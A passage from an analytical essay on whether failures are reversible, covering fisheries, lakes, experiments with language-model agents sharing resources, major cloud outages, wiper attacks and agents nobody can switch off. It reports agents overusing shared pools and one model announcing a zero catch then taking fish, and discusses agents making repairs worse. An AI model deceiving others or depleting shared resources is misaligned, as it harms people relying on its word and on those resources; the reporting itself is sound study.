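Cod may be a poor guide to shared resources in general. *Collapse and Recovery of Marine Fishes* (Hutchings, 2000) examined 90 fish stocks and found that many had recovered little or not at all up to 15 years after steep declines. Herring and their relatives recovered better than cod and haddock. But a lack of recovery is weak evidence of lasting damage if people are still fishing heavily.

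*Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* (Neubauer et al., 2013) found that moderately overfished stocks could recover quickly once fishing dropped, and were if anything more resilient than expected. Long and intense overfishing made recovery slower and much harder to predict. *Effective Fisheries Management Instrumental in Improving Fish Stock Status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) found that stocks were increasing on average across the fisheries that scientists assess, which supply about half of the world's reported catch. Unassessed stocks are probably in worse condition, since places that don't count their fish tend not to limit fishing either. Still, these studies suggest that most depleted stocks would recover if people acted early and kept catches low.

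A lake can stay damaged after people stop polluting it, because phosphorus remains in the mud. Sewage and fertiliser carry phosphorus into the lake, where it feeds algae. The algae block the light, the plants on the bottom die, and without their roots the mud clouds the water. After a town cuts its pollution, the mud keeps releasing the phosphorus it has absorbed. *Lake Responses to Reduced Nutrient Loading* (Jeppesen et al., 2005) compared 35 cases and found that this release delayed recovery, but that phosphorus in most lakes settled at a new level within 10 to 15 years.

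People can speed up a lake's recovery by removing the fish that stir up the mud. *Lake Restoration* (Søndergaard et al., 2007) reviewed such projects in Denmark and the Netherlands. More than half made the water much clearer within a few years, but most of the lakes with long records turned murky again within a decade. Removing fish once seems to have a lasting effect only if the lake's nutrient load is also low enough.

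### Language models sharing a pool

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents would stop overusing a shared resource before it collapsed. Groups of five language-model agents fished a simulated lake for twelve months. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left each month doubled up to that cap, so the agents could take 50 tonnes a month forever. If the stock fell below 5 tonnes, it never recovered. The paper also includes equivalent games about grazing and pollution. Of 15 models, the best (GPT-4o) kept the resource from collapsing in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Because the 5-tonne threshold is built into the simulation, the experiment shows whether agents will cross a threshold, but not whether real resources have one.

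Those models are now old. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found that large models could sustain the lake without help. Smaller models failed unless the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took too much. In mixed groups, a stronger model could lead weaker ones to behave better.

In results from 2026, whether AI agents sustained a shared pool depended heavily on the setup. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents shared a pool, and five of the six models with full results sustained it in every run. Agents gave up fairly little by holding back, since each also earned a share of whatever stayed in the pool. When one agent became a "king" that moved last and could take everything left, GPT-5 went from sustaining the pool in every run to sustaining it in none, and the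 pool lasted about four of the twelve rounds. GPT-4o still sustained it every time, so a newer model was not necessarily safer.

Scarcity can also keep a shared resource depleted. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared an energy reserve that refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The agents could not communicate, and each had to keep its own electricity running. They preserved the reserve when it could cover their demand, but when demand was 20% above the maximum refill rate, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs and never restored it before the run ended. They could have avoided this by cutting some of their flexible demand. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but didn't help GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3.

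Communication reduced overuse in Piatti and colleagues' study, but an announcement doesn't bind anyone. In a fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of 0, saw that the other players had taken nothing, and caught 5. That was within the safe limit of 9, but the others could no longer rely on what it announced.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding rules as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted and nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without rules and 75.0% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the success rate was 0% without rules and 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed expelling a member to reduce demand, but the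 group almost always voted this down. Starting with savings of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because agents could use the savings to support everyone. As with the fish stocks, acting early seemed to help. All 7 groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with 1 of 6 that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm warns that the early groups may simply have been healthier.

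Larger groups may find restraint harder. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for selfish or public-spirited users, then simulated users copying whichever setup earned more. In groups of 4, total earnings settled 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best, compared with 15% in groups of 64. If the game's shared pool empties, it stays empty, and by the game's equations a nearly empty pool regrows only if more than two thirds of the agents hold back. Like most of the 2026 experiments, this one used small, cheap models, and the most capable models might do better.

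### What agents could use up

Some shared digital resources refill no matter what agents do. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that can use up its pool of credits for an online service by noon, but the pool resets the next day. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which programs collecting AI training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline. An overloaded site works again once the traffic drops, provided its owners still want to run it.

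Volunteers' time, like a fish stock, can stay depleted after the damage stops. Much of the world's software depends on code that unpaid maintainers look after, and every bug report takes them time to read, even a useless one. Suppose that a project needs 60 hours of work a week, split evenly among ten volunteers, and that volunteers quit when their share exceeds 8 hours. Each does 6 hours until agents send in enough reports to raise the total to 90. Each volunteer now has 9 hours, so one quits, which leaves the others with 10 hours each, and more quit. If the extra reports stop while eight volunteers are left, they have 7.5 hours each and the project survives. If only seven are left, they have about 8.6 hours each and keep quitting, even though the total workload is back to normal.

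Unlike cod, software maintainers can turn work away. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its payments for bug reports after a flood of poor AI-written submissions. In the example, seven volunteers could save the project by turning away just over 4 hours of work a week. New volunteers can also join from elsewhere, and anyone can copy the code and start again. But a copy still needs people willing to maintain it, and former volunteers may not come back if they have lost trust in the people sending reports.

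Reliable human-written text is harder to deplete, since reading or copying it doesn't use it up. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that this decline stays limited if developers keep the original human data and add the new output to it, so an archive of older text protects against the worst case.

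But an archive can't contain what people haven't written yet. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% relative to comparable sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Many people may have got good answers faster, so the decline isn't necessarily a loss. It becomes a problem if new software arrives and nobody has written publicly about how it fails. Agents could fill part of that gap by testing the software and publishing the results, which would be reliable wherever someone could run the code and check.

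## Can a failure disable the tools needed to repair it?

Some failures take away the means of correcting them. When the northern cod were scarcest, by contrast, scientists could still count them and the government could still change the quota. The simplest way for a failure to prevent its own repair is circular dependence, where repairing A requires B and repairing B requires A.

Suppose a company has a network, a console that engineers use to repair the network, and a login service that lets the engineers into the console. In this graph, an arrow means "needs, in order to start":

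```
network ---> repair console ---> login service
   ^                                   |
   |                                   |
   +-----------------------------------+
```

A circular dependency among three services can go unnoticed while they are all running. If only the login service fails, it can restart because the network is still up. But if all three fail together, none can restart, because each needs another to be running first.

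To check whether a group of systems can restart from nothing, switch on whatever needs nothing else, then whatever now has everything it needs, and so on. Any system that never comes on is either in a loop or depends on one. The remedy is an independent starting point, meaning a system that can start without the others. In the graph above, any of the three would do. But a real console usually reaches the company's equipment over the network, so it needs the network as well as the login service. This extra arrow makes the choice matter:

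| Independent starting point | Restart order with three arrows | Restart order with the extra arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A login service that works without the network | login, console, network | login only |
| A console with its own line and its own passwords | console, network, login | console, network, login |
| An engineer who resets the network by hand | network, login, console | network, login, console |

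With the extra arrow, a backup login service doesn't help even if it works perfectly, because the console and the network still depend on each other.

Power grids have the same problem. Most large power stations need electricity to start their pumps, fans and controls, and they normally take it from the grid. After a total blackout, operators begin with a "black start" station, such as a hydroelectric dam, that can start without outside power. It supplies a larger station, which supplies others, and the operators reconnect customers in blocks so that demand doesn't exceed supply. Grid operators pay some stations to keep this ability, even though it is almost never needed.

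### Engineers locked out

On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command cut all of those connections instead, and a bug let it past the system that checks for such mistakes, according to Data Center Dynamics. Facebook's services then dropped out of DNS, the directory that turns names like facebook.com into numeric addresses. Many of the engineers' own tools relied on DNS, so they stopped working too. The engineers also lost their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, as Facebook (2021) explained the next day.

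During Facebook's 2021 outage, engineers had to go to the data centres in person because the emergency connection, which was supposed to be independent, failed along with the network. The buildings were hard to enter by design, and the routers were hard to modify even up close. Elsewhere, employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's security login, which ran on Facebook. Engineers ended the outage after about seven hours by working on the machines on site. Easier access to the routers would have shortened it, but would also have helped intruders the rest of the time.

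Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, had a longer outage in July 2022. Its mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network. A configuration error during an upgrade flooded the core routers with data and crashed them, according to BIV. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, including institutions that provide electronic payments, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator. Rogers's engineers also lost their management network, the connections they used to control the equipment. The review found that human error started the outage and that deficiencies in network management and systems made it worse, according to MobileSyrup's *July 2022 Rogers outage caused by human error, prolonged by management ‘deficiencies’* (2024). Rogers has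 since changed the design of its management network.

A fault can also break the rollback tool. In September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's deployment system sent an update for Azure AD, the company's login service, straight to customers instead of to a test group. Microsoft noticed the problem within five minutes, but the defect had corrupted the deployment system's records, so the automatic rollback failed. Engineers had to bypass the system and change the settings by hand, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. Customers who couldn't log in couldn't read Microsoft's updates about the outage either, because the status pages required a login.

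Sometimes a failure disables the usual means of repair but leaves a slower one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices (UPI, *Microsoft still trying to fix software glitches on Teams, Outlook platforms*, 2024). A computer that crashes whenever it starts can't reliably download its own repair, so staff had to fix machines by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work, or roughly 1,000 people working for a year. Most of the work took only days because thousands of organisations shared it. A single small team responsible for all the machines would have needed many years.

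### The fix that did not end the outage

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a clear example of a repair that created a new problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automation behind DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program repeatedly plans which servers should answer requests to DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program, called the Enactor, write these plans into DNS. Each Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in use, but only before it starts writing.

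One Enactor checked a plan, say plan 10, and was then delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor finished applying a newer plan, say plan 30. The first then wrote plan 10 over plan 30, and the second, cleaning up old plans, deleted plan 10. This left an empty DNS record, so nothing could find the database, and it put the system in a state that none of the three Enactors could correct. AWS ran three copies for resilience, and each followed its rules, so this was an emergent failure in a system much simpler than a group of AI agents.

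| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | The DNS record goes empty |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers trace the problem to DNS |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes revive internal tools that the engineers need for further repairs |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring DNS |
| 4:14 am | They begin restarting the machines that manage server leases |
| 5:28 am | All leases are back, but new servers wait for network settings |
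| 10:36 am | Network settings arrive at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | Launches of new servers are fully normal |

Most of the delay after 2:25 am came from having to renew server leases. AWS's rented computers run on physical servers, and a management system must hold a current lease on a server before it can launch anything new there. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them across the whole fleet at once.

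Suppose 2,000 servers need a lease, the system handles 100 requests a minute, and a request expires after five minutes. The first 500 requests succeed. The other 1,500 expire in the queue and the servers send them again, as in a retry storm. The first 500 leases then run out too, because their renewal requests are waiting in the same queue. If only 400 servers had asked at a time, the system would have answered every request within four minutes.

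AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this metastable failure, so the engineers proceeded carefully. They tried several remedies before succeeding by limiting incoming requests and restarting some of the machines, which emptied those machines' queues.

Some of AWS's other safeguards hindered the recovery. A health checker kept taking working equipment out of service because the network settings for new machines hadn't arrived yet, and engineers had to switch off the automatic response. Automation for Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines with new ones that couldn't launch, and some customers didn't get their systems back until 4:05 am on 21 October. Customers also couldn't file support requests until 2:40 am on 20 October. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but an account system was returning wrong answers, and the backup plan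 covered only the case where it returned an error.

### Microsoft, November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12–13 November 2026 was the largest recent test of these recovery methods. The company's preliminary report gave three main causes, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*:

- a software fix from July contained a hidden defect that made gateway servers, which handle incoming connections, seize up under certain loads;
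- about 15 hours before the outage, the chat service Teams moved its traffic to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email system;
- nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.

The final report listed peak North American demand as a fourth factor. As servers failed, Microsoft's traffic system moved their load to the remaining servers, which then failed too. More than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and some British hospital staff went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

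Restarting the servers didn't work, because they failed again as soon as they received the waiting traffic. If a team restarts 500 servers an hour and each fails after half an hour, no more than 250 are ever running. Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly remove a change from months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the older code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use.

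The engineers coordinated in Teams, exchanging more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that internal memos described a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. Teams itself depended on the failing gateway until Microsoft moved it to the backup, and it worked for most of the outage. If Teams had been down for as long as email, the engineers would have had to find another way to talk.

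Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, but the margin was narrow. Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, about as long as the outage lasted, and engineers extended this to 48 hours. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days did expire. A reversible outage can cause permanent losses when it outlasts deadlines like these.

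The outage also affected AI services that connect to Microsoft 365. OpenAI reported elevated errors in its connector, and Anthropic said that its connector's mail, calendar and search tools failed on many requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. An agent could therefore have a working model but be unable to read the email it needed for its task. Switching to a backup AI provider would not have helped, because it would have lost access to the same mailbox.

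### What officials said about AI that month

Several other large systems failed within days, and people began to suspect hackers and rogue agents (Protos, 2026). The most disruptive failure was a nationwide halt to US flight departures on 13 November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the trouble started around 3:30 pm and flights resumed at 8:15 pm. A contractor had been replacing copper lines with fibre, and data from two sites flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of "any AI-related issues" (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

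Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI. JPMorgan Chase, whose payments slowed on 16 November, blamed a software bug and said the problem was not cyber-related. NDTV Profit reports that Apple blamed an internal update for its outage the next day. In these accounts, only Microsoft and the FAA addressed AI directly. Their statements came early, and the FAA had not yet found the root cause, so they deserve some caution. But the faults they describe were familiar before companies used agents, and a data flood from a botched upgrade is almost exactly what happened to Rogers.

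The FAA's network also became stable before anyone knew why it had failed. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the contractor blocked the two sites, and the FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the routers there and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. So a repair crew can sometimes stabilize a network without a full diagnosis if it can isolate the source of the failure.

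### Agents as repairers

Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data about the health of its systems, and it wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. But the agents might not be available in an outage. An agent needs a model running in a data centre, a login, and a route to the broken system. If the cloud it is supposed to repair hosts any of these, the outage could disable the agent too.

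An agent's average reliability is a poor guide to whether it will be available for a repair. An agent that works 99.9% of the time is down about nine hours a year, and if the cloud is down during those same hours, the agent is never available to repair it. In the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue, and an agent using the same tools would have been stuck too. A company can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model on its own hardware, with separate passwords and a separate connection. It should then test this setup with the main cloud switched off, because Facebook also thought it had a separate connection, and that connection failed during its outage.

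People also disagree about how much agents should do. Boris Tane, an engineer who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond to alerts first and fix what they can, calling a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but worries about complex incidents in which the agent doesn't realise it is out of its depth. It tries a repair that makes things worse, then tries another, and people get involved only after several failures. They then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways their operators wouldn't expect.

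The outages above give him some support. AWS and Microsoft both had to switch off automatic responses during their repairs, and those programs were far simpler than an AI agent. But an agent might have noticed that its actions weren't working, which AWS's health checker could not do.

Diagnosis seems like the better place to start using agents. Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to establish that the overload came from missing servers and not from extra traffic, and about eight hours to find that competing processes were blocking connections. A read-only agent that could search all the scattered records at once might have cut that to minutes. This would have shortened the outage by about a third at most, because most of the remaining time went into preparing the update and applying it to servers in batches. Speeding up the repair itself would require agents that can make changes.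 A sensible precaution would be to let them take only steps they can undo, and to make them stop and call a person after two failed attempts.

That would not be enough if many companies' agents responded to the same outage. For example, 10,000 customers might each have an agent that moves its work to another region when the first one fails. Each move is reasonable, but together they could overload the second region, much as Microsoft's redirected traffic overloaded its healthy servers. Limiting each agent's attempts doesn't prevent this, because each may need only one. The cloud provider would have to limit how fast customers can move work into the second region.

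### Why these outages ended

All of these outages ended because something outside the loop survived. Facebook's routers were undamaged and people could get to them, AWS's engineers could still restart the stalled machines, and Microsoft still had the older, stable code. People are a particularly robust starting point for repairs because they can walk into a building without using the company's network.

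For an outage like these to become irreversible, every independent starting point for repair would have to be missing at once. That could happen if nobody could reach the equipment by any route, if those who could reach it lacked the knowledge or authority to repair it, or if they had no intact version to restore, for instance because the failure had also wiped the saved copies. None of the outages came close to this. Access alone would also not be enough if agents or waiting traffic kept breaking machines faster than people could fix them and nobody could cut the machines off first.

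The hardest loops to find would cross company boundaries. For example, company A's repair agents might use company B's model, while B's engineers log in through a service that A runs. Neither company would see a loop in its own systems, but if both failed together, each would need the other to recover first. A single operator can look for loops by practising a restart, and AWS is building tests that exercise the lease recovery that failed, but nobody can switch off a whole agent ecosystem to test whether it restarts. An easier check would be for each major provider to list what it needs to restart from nothing, and for a regulator to combine the lists. Providers might reasonably object to publishing their lists, since this would also help attackers choose targets.

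## How long does it take to rebuild what was destroyed?

Facebook's and Microsoft's engineers still had their machines and data during the outages, and only had to get them running again. Other failures destroy the data. The clearest examples are attacks with wipers, programs that erase or scramble every computer they reach, and the victim has to rebuild from whatever copies survive. These attacks are deliberate, but they are a reasonable guide to how long a company would need to recover if a group of agents accidentally deleted the same things, because the repair work is much the same.

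### Maersk, 2017

In June 2017, data-destroying malware called NotPetya hit Maersk, a Danish company that ran nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. It destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications, according to Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. Work stopped at 17 of the company's 76 ports, and staff took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, *NotPetya*, 2021).

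Maersk had backups of most individual servers, but it had also lost its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that record every user and machine and what each may access. Maersk had planned to restore any lost domain controller from the others, which is impossible if all of them fail together.

One copy survived because a power cut happened to have disconnected its office from the network. Steinberg and colleagues place the office in Ghana and say its connection was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried the drive to Nigeria and another flew with it to Britain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO*, Banks says the office was in Lagos, Nigeria, and the company jet collected the drive. The drive passes through Nigeria in both versions, which may explain the discrepancy.

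Maersk's people also disagree about how much the drive mattered. Riviera reports that a later security chief, Mr Powell, called it the only reason the company could recover. Banks says it saved as much as four weeks. Banks's version seems more likely, since he ran the recovery, and a company can re-create a list of its own staff and computers by asking around. If he is right, losing the last copy of the directory would have slowed the recovery but not prevented it.

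Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery* gives most of the timeline:

| Time since the attack | Progress |
|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Staff retrieve the directory and design a new Windows setup |
| Days 4–9 | They rebuild the directory and the first 2,000 laptops |
| 2 weeks | All global applications are back |
| 4 weeks | All laptops are back |
| 2–3 months | The company is fully recovered (accounts differ) |

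*Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, a consultancy that helped Maersk rebuild, says that rebuilding all of the company's technology took five weeks. The often-repeated figure of ten days comes from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. According to CIO Dive, he said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in that time, and that the job would normally take at least six months. Ten days may be right for the core systems, but it doesn't fit Banks's four weeks for the laptops.

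The cost is just as uncertain. Maersk's own estimate was $250–300 million, while in 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Maersk could afford either amount. It also got help from port authorities, which had no duty to give it. They let the company move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards. Banks says that 95% of containers still arrived on time.

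### Aramco, Kyivstar and Stryker

In August 2012, data-wiping malware hit about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Two weeks later, the company said it had cleaned all of them and restored its main internal network services (The Register, 2012). Oil production ran on separate systems, which the attack did not reach. Chris Kubecka, a security adviser who worked on the recovery, said the company took five months to bring its system back online (CNN, *The inside story of the biggest hack in history*, 2015). Both accounts could be true if the company's statement covered basic services and Kubecka's included the new, more secure network.

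According to Dark Reading's *Inside The Aftermath Of The Saudi Aramco Breach*, Aramco decided that sorting out which of its wiped drives it could reuse would take too long, so it flew staff to factories in Southeast Asia and bought 50,000 new ones. Few victims could afford to get replacements ahead of other buyers this way.

Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, recovered much faster. The attack of 12 December 2023 cut off about 24 million users and wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs, a Ukrainian security official told Reuters (Insurance Journal, 2024). Kyivstar restored its last service, international roaming, a week later (Ukrainska Pravda, *Kyivstar mobile operator restores 100% of services*, 2023). It probably helped that virtual servers are computers simulated in software, so engineers can create new ones on the same hardware without waiting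 for a delivery.

The attackers also tried to hit Kyivstar again while it was recovering. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says it blocked several attempts and that other operators might not have withstood a longer overload from the extra traffic. Deloitte's team at Maersk had to make sure the malware couldn't infect the new machines. Agents that are still running could undo repairs in the same way.

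In a more recent case, attackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, on 11 March 2026. They claimed to have wiped more than 200,000, according to MassDevice. Sales representatives took some orders by hand. Most manufacturing was running again by the end of the month, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stryker restores most manufacturing after cyberattack* (2026). On 9 April, about four weeks after the attack, the company told regulators that its factories were fully operational.

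Stryker found no evidence of malware. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers misused Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' devices. So administrator access to an ordinary tool was enough to cause the damage, and an agent with the same access could presumably cause similar damage by mistake.

### Data that nobody got back

CloudNordic and its sister company AzeroCloud were Danish firms that hosted websites, email and files for other businesses. In August 2023, criminals encrypted all their server disks and their primary and secondary backup systems, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting company customers lose all their data following ransomware attack*. CloudNordic said it could not and would not pay the ransom, and that most of its customers had lost all the data they kept with it, TechTarget reports. According to Danish press reports, the attack affected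 hundreds of companies. The firms' director did not expect to have any customers left, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack*.

The attackers may have had a key that would have unlocked the data, and police sometimes recover such keys years later. If the attackers did have one, the loss was irreversible because only they could reverse it, and the company couldn't afford the price they charged. Customers who had kept their own copies could move to another host.

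On 26 September 2025, a fire damaged a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, that runs much of the national government's computing. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat. The only destroyed system without a backup was the G-Drive, where officials stored their work documents. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there, according to The Asia Business Daily.

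An unnamed official said that the G-Drive was too large to back up. It held 858 terabytes, which would fit on 43 disks of 20 terabytes each. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* makes the same objection. The Asia Business Daily adds that the storage was slow, which would have made copying harder. But even a copy that took months to make would have saved most of the files.

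The other 95 destroyed systems had backups but could not be restored quickly. None had standby servers ready to take over, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, and the government expected to need up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Tom's Hardware reported that only 17.8% of services were back online by 4 October, although the fire had spared about 85% of the systems. A backup preserves the data, but people still need somewhere to run the systems and time to reconnect everything.

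### Why the copy matters most

The companies that recovered had hardware, specialists and surviving copies, and the copies mattered most. CloudNordic hired outside experts and South Korea had the resources of a rich country, but neither could get the lost data back. Maersk had surviving copies and recovered, although it lost far more machines than CloudNordic can have owned. More money and more people shorten a recovery only if a copy survives.

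The surviving copy also has to be out of reach of whatever destroyed the original. Banks concluded that companies should assume an attack will hit any backup connected to the network, and recommended disconnecting backups in rotation so that at least one is always offline. The same reasoning applies to agents, because a backup is nearly useless against the mistakes of an agent that can delete both it and the database.

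Like the published outage reports, these cases probably make recovery look easier than it is, because a small firm that loses everything usually closes. CloudNordic hosted hundreds of businesses, and it's hard to say how many survived.

### When many companies fail together

Maersk relied on people and supplies that the attack had not affected. It borrowed cloud engineers from companies that had escaped it and had trouble finding enough USB sticks because no shop had enough in stock. NotPetya hit about 7,000 companies by Banks's count, and when he called Microsoft's chief executive for help, he learned that others had already called.

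Suppose one rebuild takes 6,000 specialist-days, which is the peak of 600 people at Maersk's recovery centre multiplied by the chairman's figure of ten days. If 1,000 firms of this size fail together, they need 6 million specialist-days. With only 20,000 suitable specialists, the work would take 300 days.

The order of the work matters too. If the specialists are spread evenly, every firm waits the full 300 days. If they instead work in teams of 600, they can rebuild about 33 firms at a time, and the average wait falls to 155 days. No firm recovers later than under the even split, and most recover much sooner. But someone has to choose which firms go first, and if firms bid for specialists, hospitals will not necessarily come first.

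The wait can also make a temporary loss permanent. If each firm can survive 90 days without its systems, only about 300 of the 1,000 recover in time. All 1,000 could have recovered if they had failed one at a time, at least ten days apart.

The 300-day figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Deloitte says it had just over 130 people assigned, while Banks mentions 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM. If each firm needed 10,000 people for ten days, the queue would last nearly 14 years. But most firms are much smaller than Maersk, and if the average firm needed a tenth of the work assumed in the 300-day estimate, the queue would last 30 days.

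The number of specialists isn't fixed either. Maersk trained its sales and support staff to set up PCs, freeing the technical staff for harder work. AI agents could help more. If they did nine tenths of the work, the 300 days would fall to 30, provided the agents didn't run on the systems that had failed. But if agents caused the failure, firms might be reluctant, with good reason, to let similar agents rebuild their networks.

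Simultaneous failures also leave customers without an alternative. When Kyivstar went down, many Ukrainians could use another operator for a week. If all the operators had failed together, an outage of the same length would have done much more harm.

### Equipment that someone has to build

The wipers above ruined little hardware, but software can destroy equipment. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to connect it to the grid out of step. Agents that control industrial equipment could cause similar damage, although separate safety devices should prevent most of it.

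Recovery from physical damage can't finish until the last essential part is replaced. Servers and hard drives are mass-produced, so replacements are usually available within weeks. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are built to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for one. Waits for large power-station gas turbines have been similar.

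A normal waiting time can be a poor guide to the wait after a disaster, because much of it is time spent behind other customers. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's factories can make 100 transformers of some type a year, that ordinary orders take up 90 of them, and that a failure destroys 50. Leaving aside the time to build and ship each one, the last victim waits this long:

| Spare transformers in storage | Ordinary orders continue | Victims go first |
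|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 6 months |
| 30 | 2 years | about 10 weeks |

Giving victims priority at the factories shortens their wait more than the stockpile does, and it costs less in advance. But the factories' other customers then wait longer, and a government can require this only of factories in its own country. Aramco's purchase involved a similar trade-off on a small scale, since other buyers paid slightly more for hard drives for several months.

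Stockpiled parts can be used without anyone's permission, and some American utilities share spare transformers for this reason. However, transformers differ in voltage and size, so a spare may not fit. Cheap parts are easier to stock, but a recovery can stall for lack of one part that nobody thought to store.

### Delay or permanent loss

Whether recovery is possible depends mostly on whether people can remake what was lost. Engineers can buy servers, reinstall programs and build transformers, so losing these causes a delay, which may last years for the equipment that takes longest to replace. People can also re-create some information. For example, an official who lost a report on the G-Drive may be able to rewrite it from memory and old emails. But nobody can repeat an interview with a witness who has since died, so losing the only recording is permanent.

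The permanent losses so far have been limited in scope. Danish companies could still find web hosting after CloudNordic collapsed, and the South Korean government kept working without the G-Drive. As defined earlier, these were irreversible harms, not irreversible states of a whole system. It would be more serious to lose the only copy of a record that many parties need to deal with one another, such as a land registry, because they might then make conflicting claims.

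People also notice wipers within hours, which helps the victim. Agents that slowly filled a database with plausible mistakes would be harder to deal with. If a company makes an offline copy every week and keeps each one for eight weeks, and the errors begin ten weeks before anyone notices, every copy contains some of them. Even with intact machines, plenty of specialists and eight backups, the company would have to work out which entries were true.

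## What if no one can switch the agents off?

Maersk could rebuild because its staff kept the malware off the new machines. A company whose own agents had done the damage would have to stop them before it could rebuild. This is normally easy. The operator can end the program, the model's developer can block the account, the cloud provider can suspend the server, and the bank can freeze the card. The agents can't be switched off only if all of these fail. Older kinds of software have come close to being impossible to switch off, either because their authors gave up control or because the software spread to more machines than anyone could clean.

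### Programs that nobody can change

A public blockchain is a record that thousands of computers keep in identical copies and update by common rules. Ethereum, one of the largest, also stores programs called smart contracts, which run whenever someone pays a fee to use them. Many contracts have an administrator, who holds a key that can pause or change them. If the administrator gives up the key, nobody can change the contract, and it will run for as long as Ethereum does.

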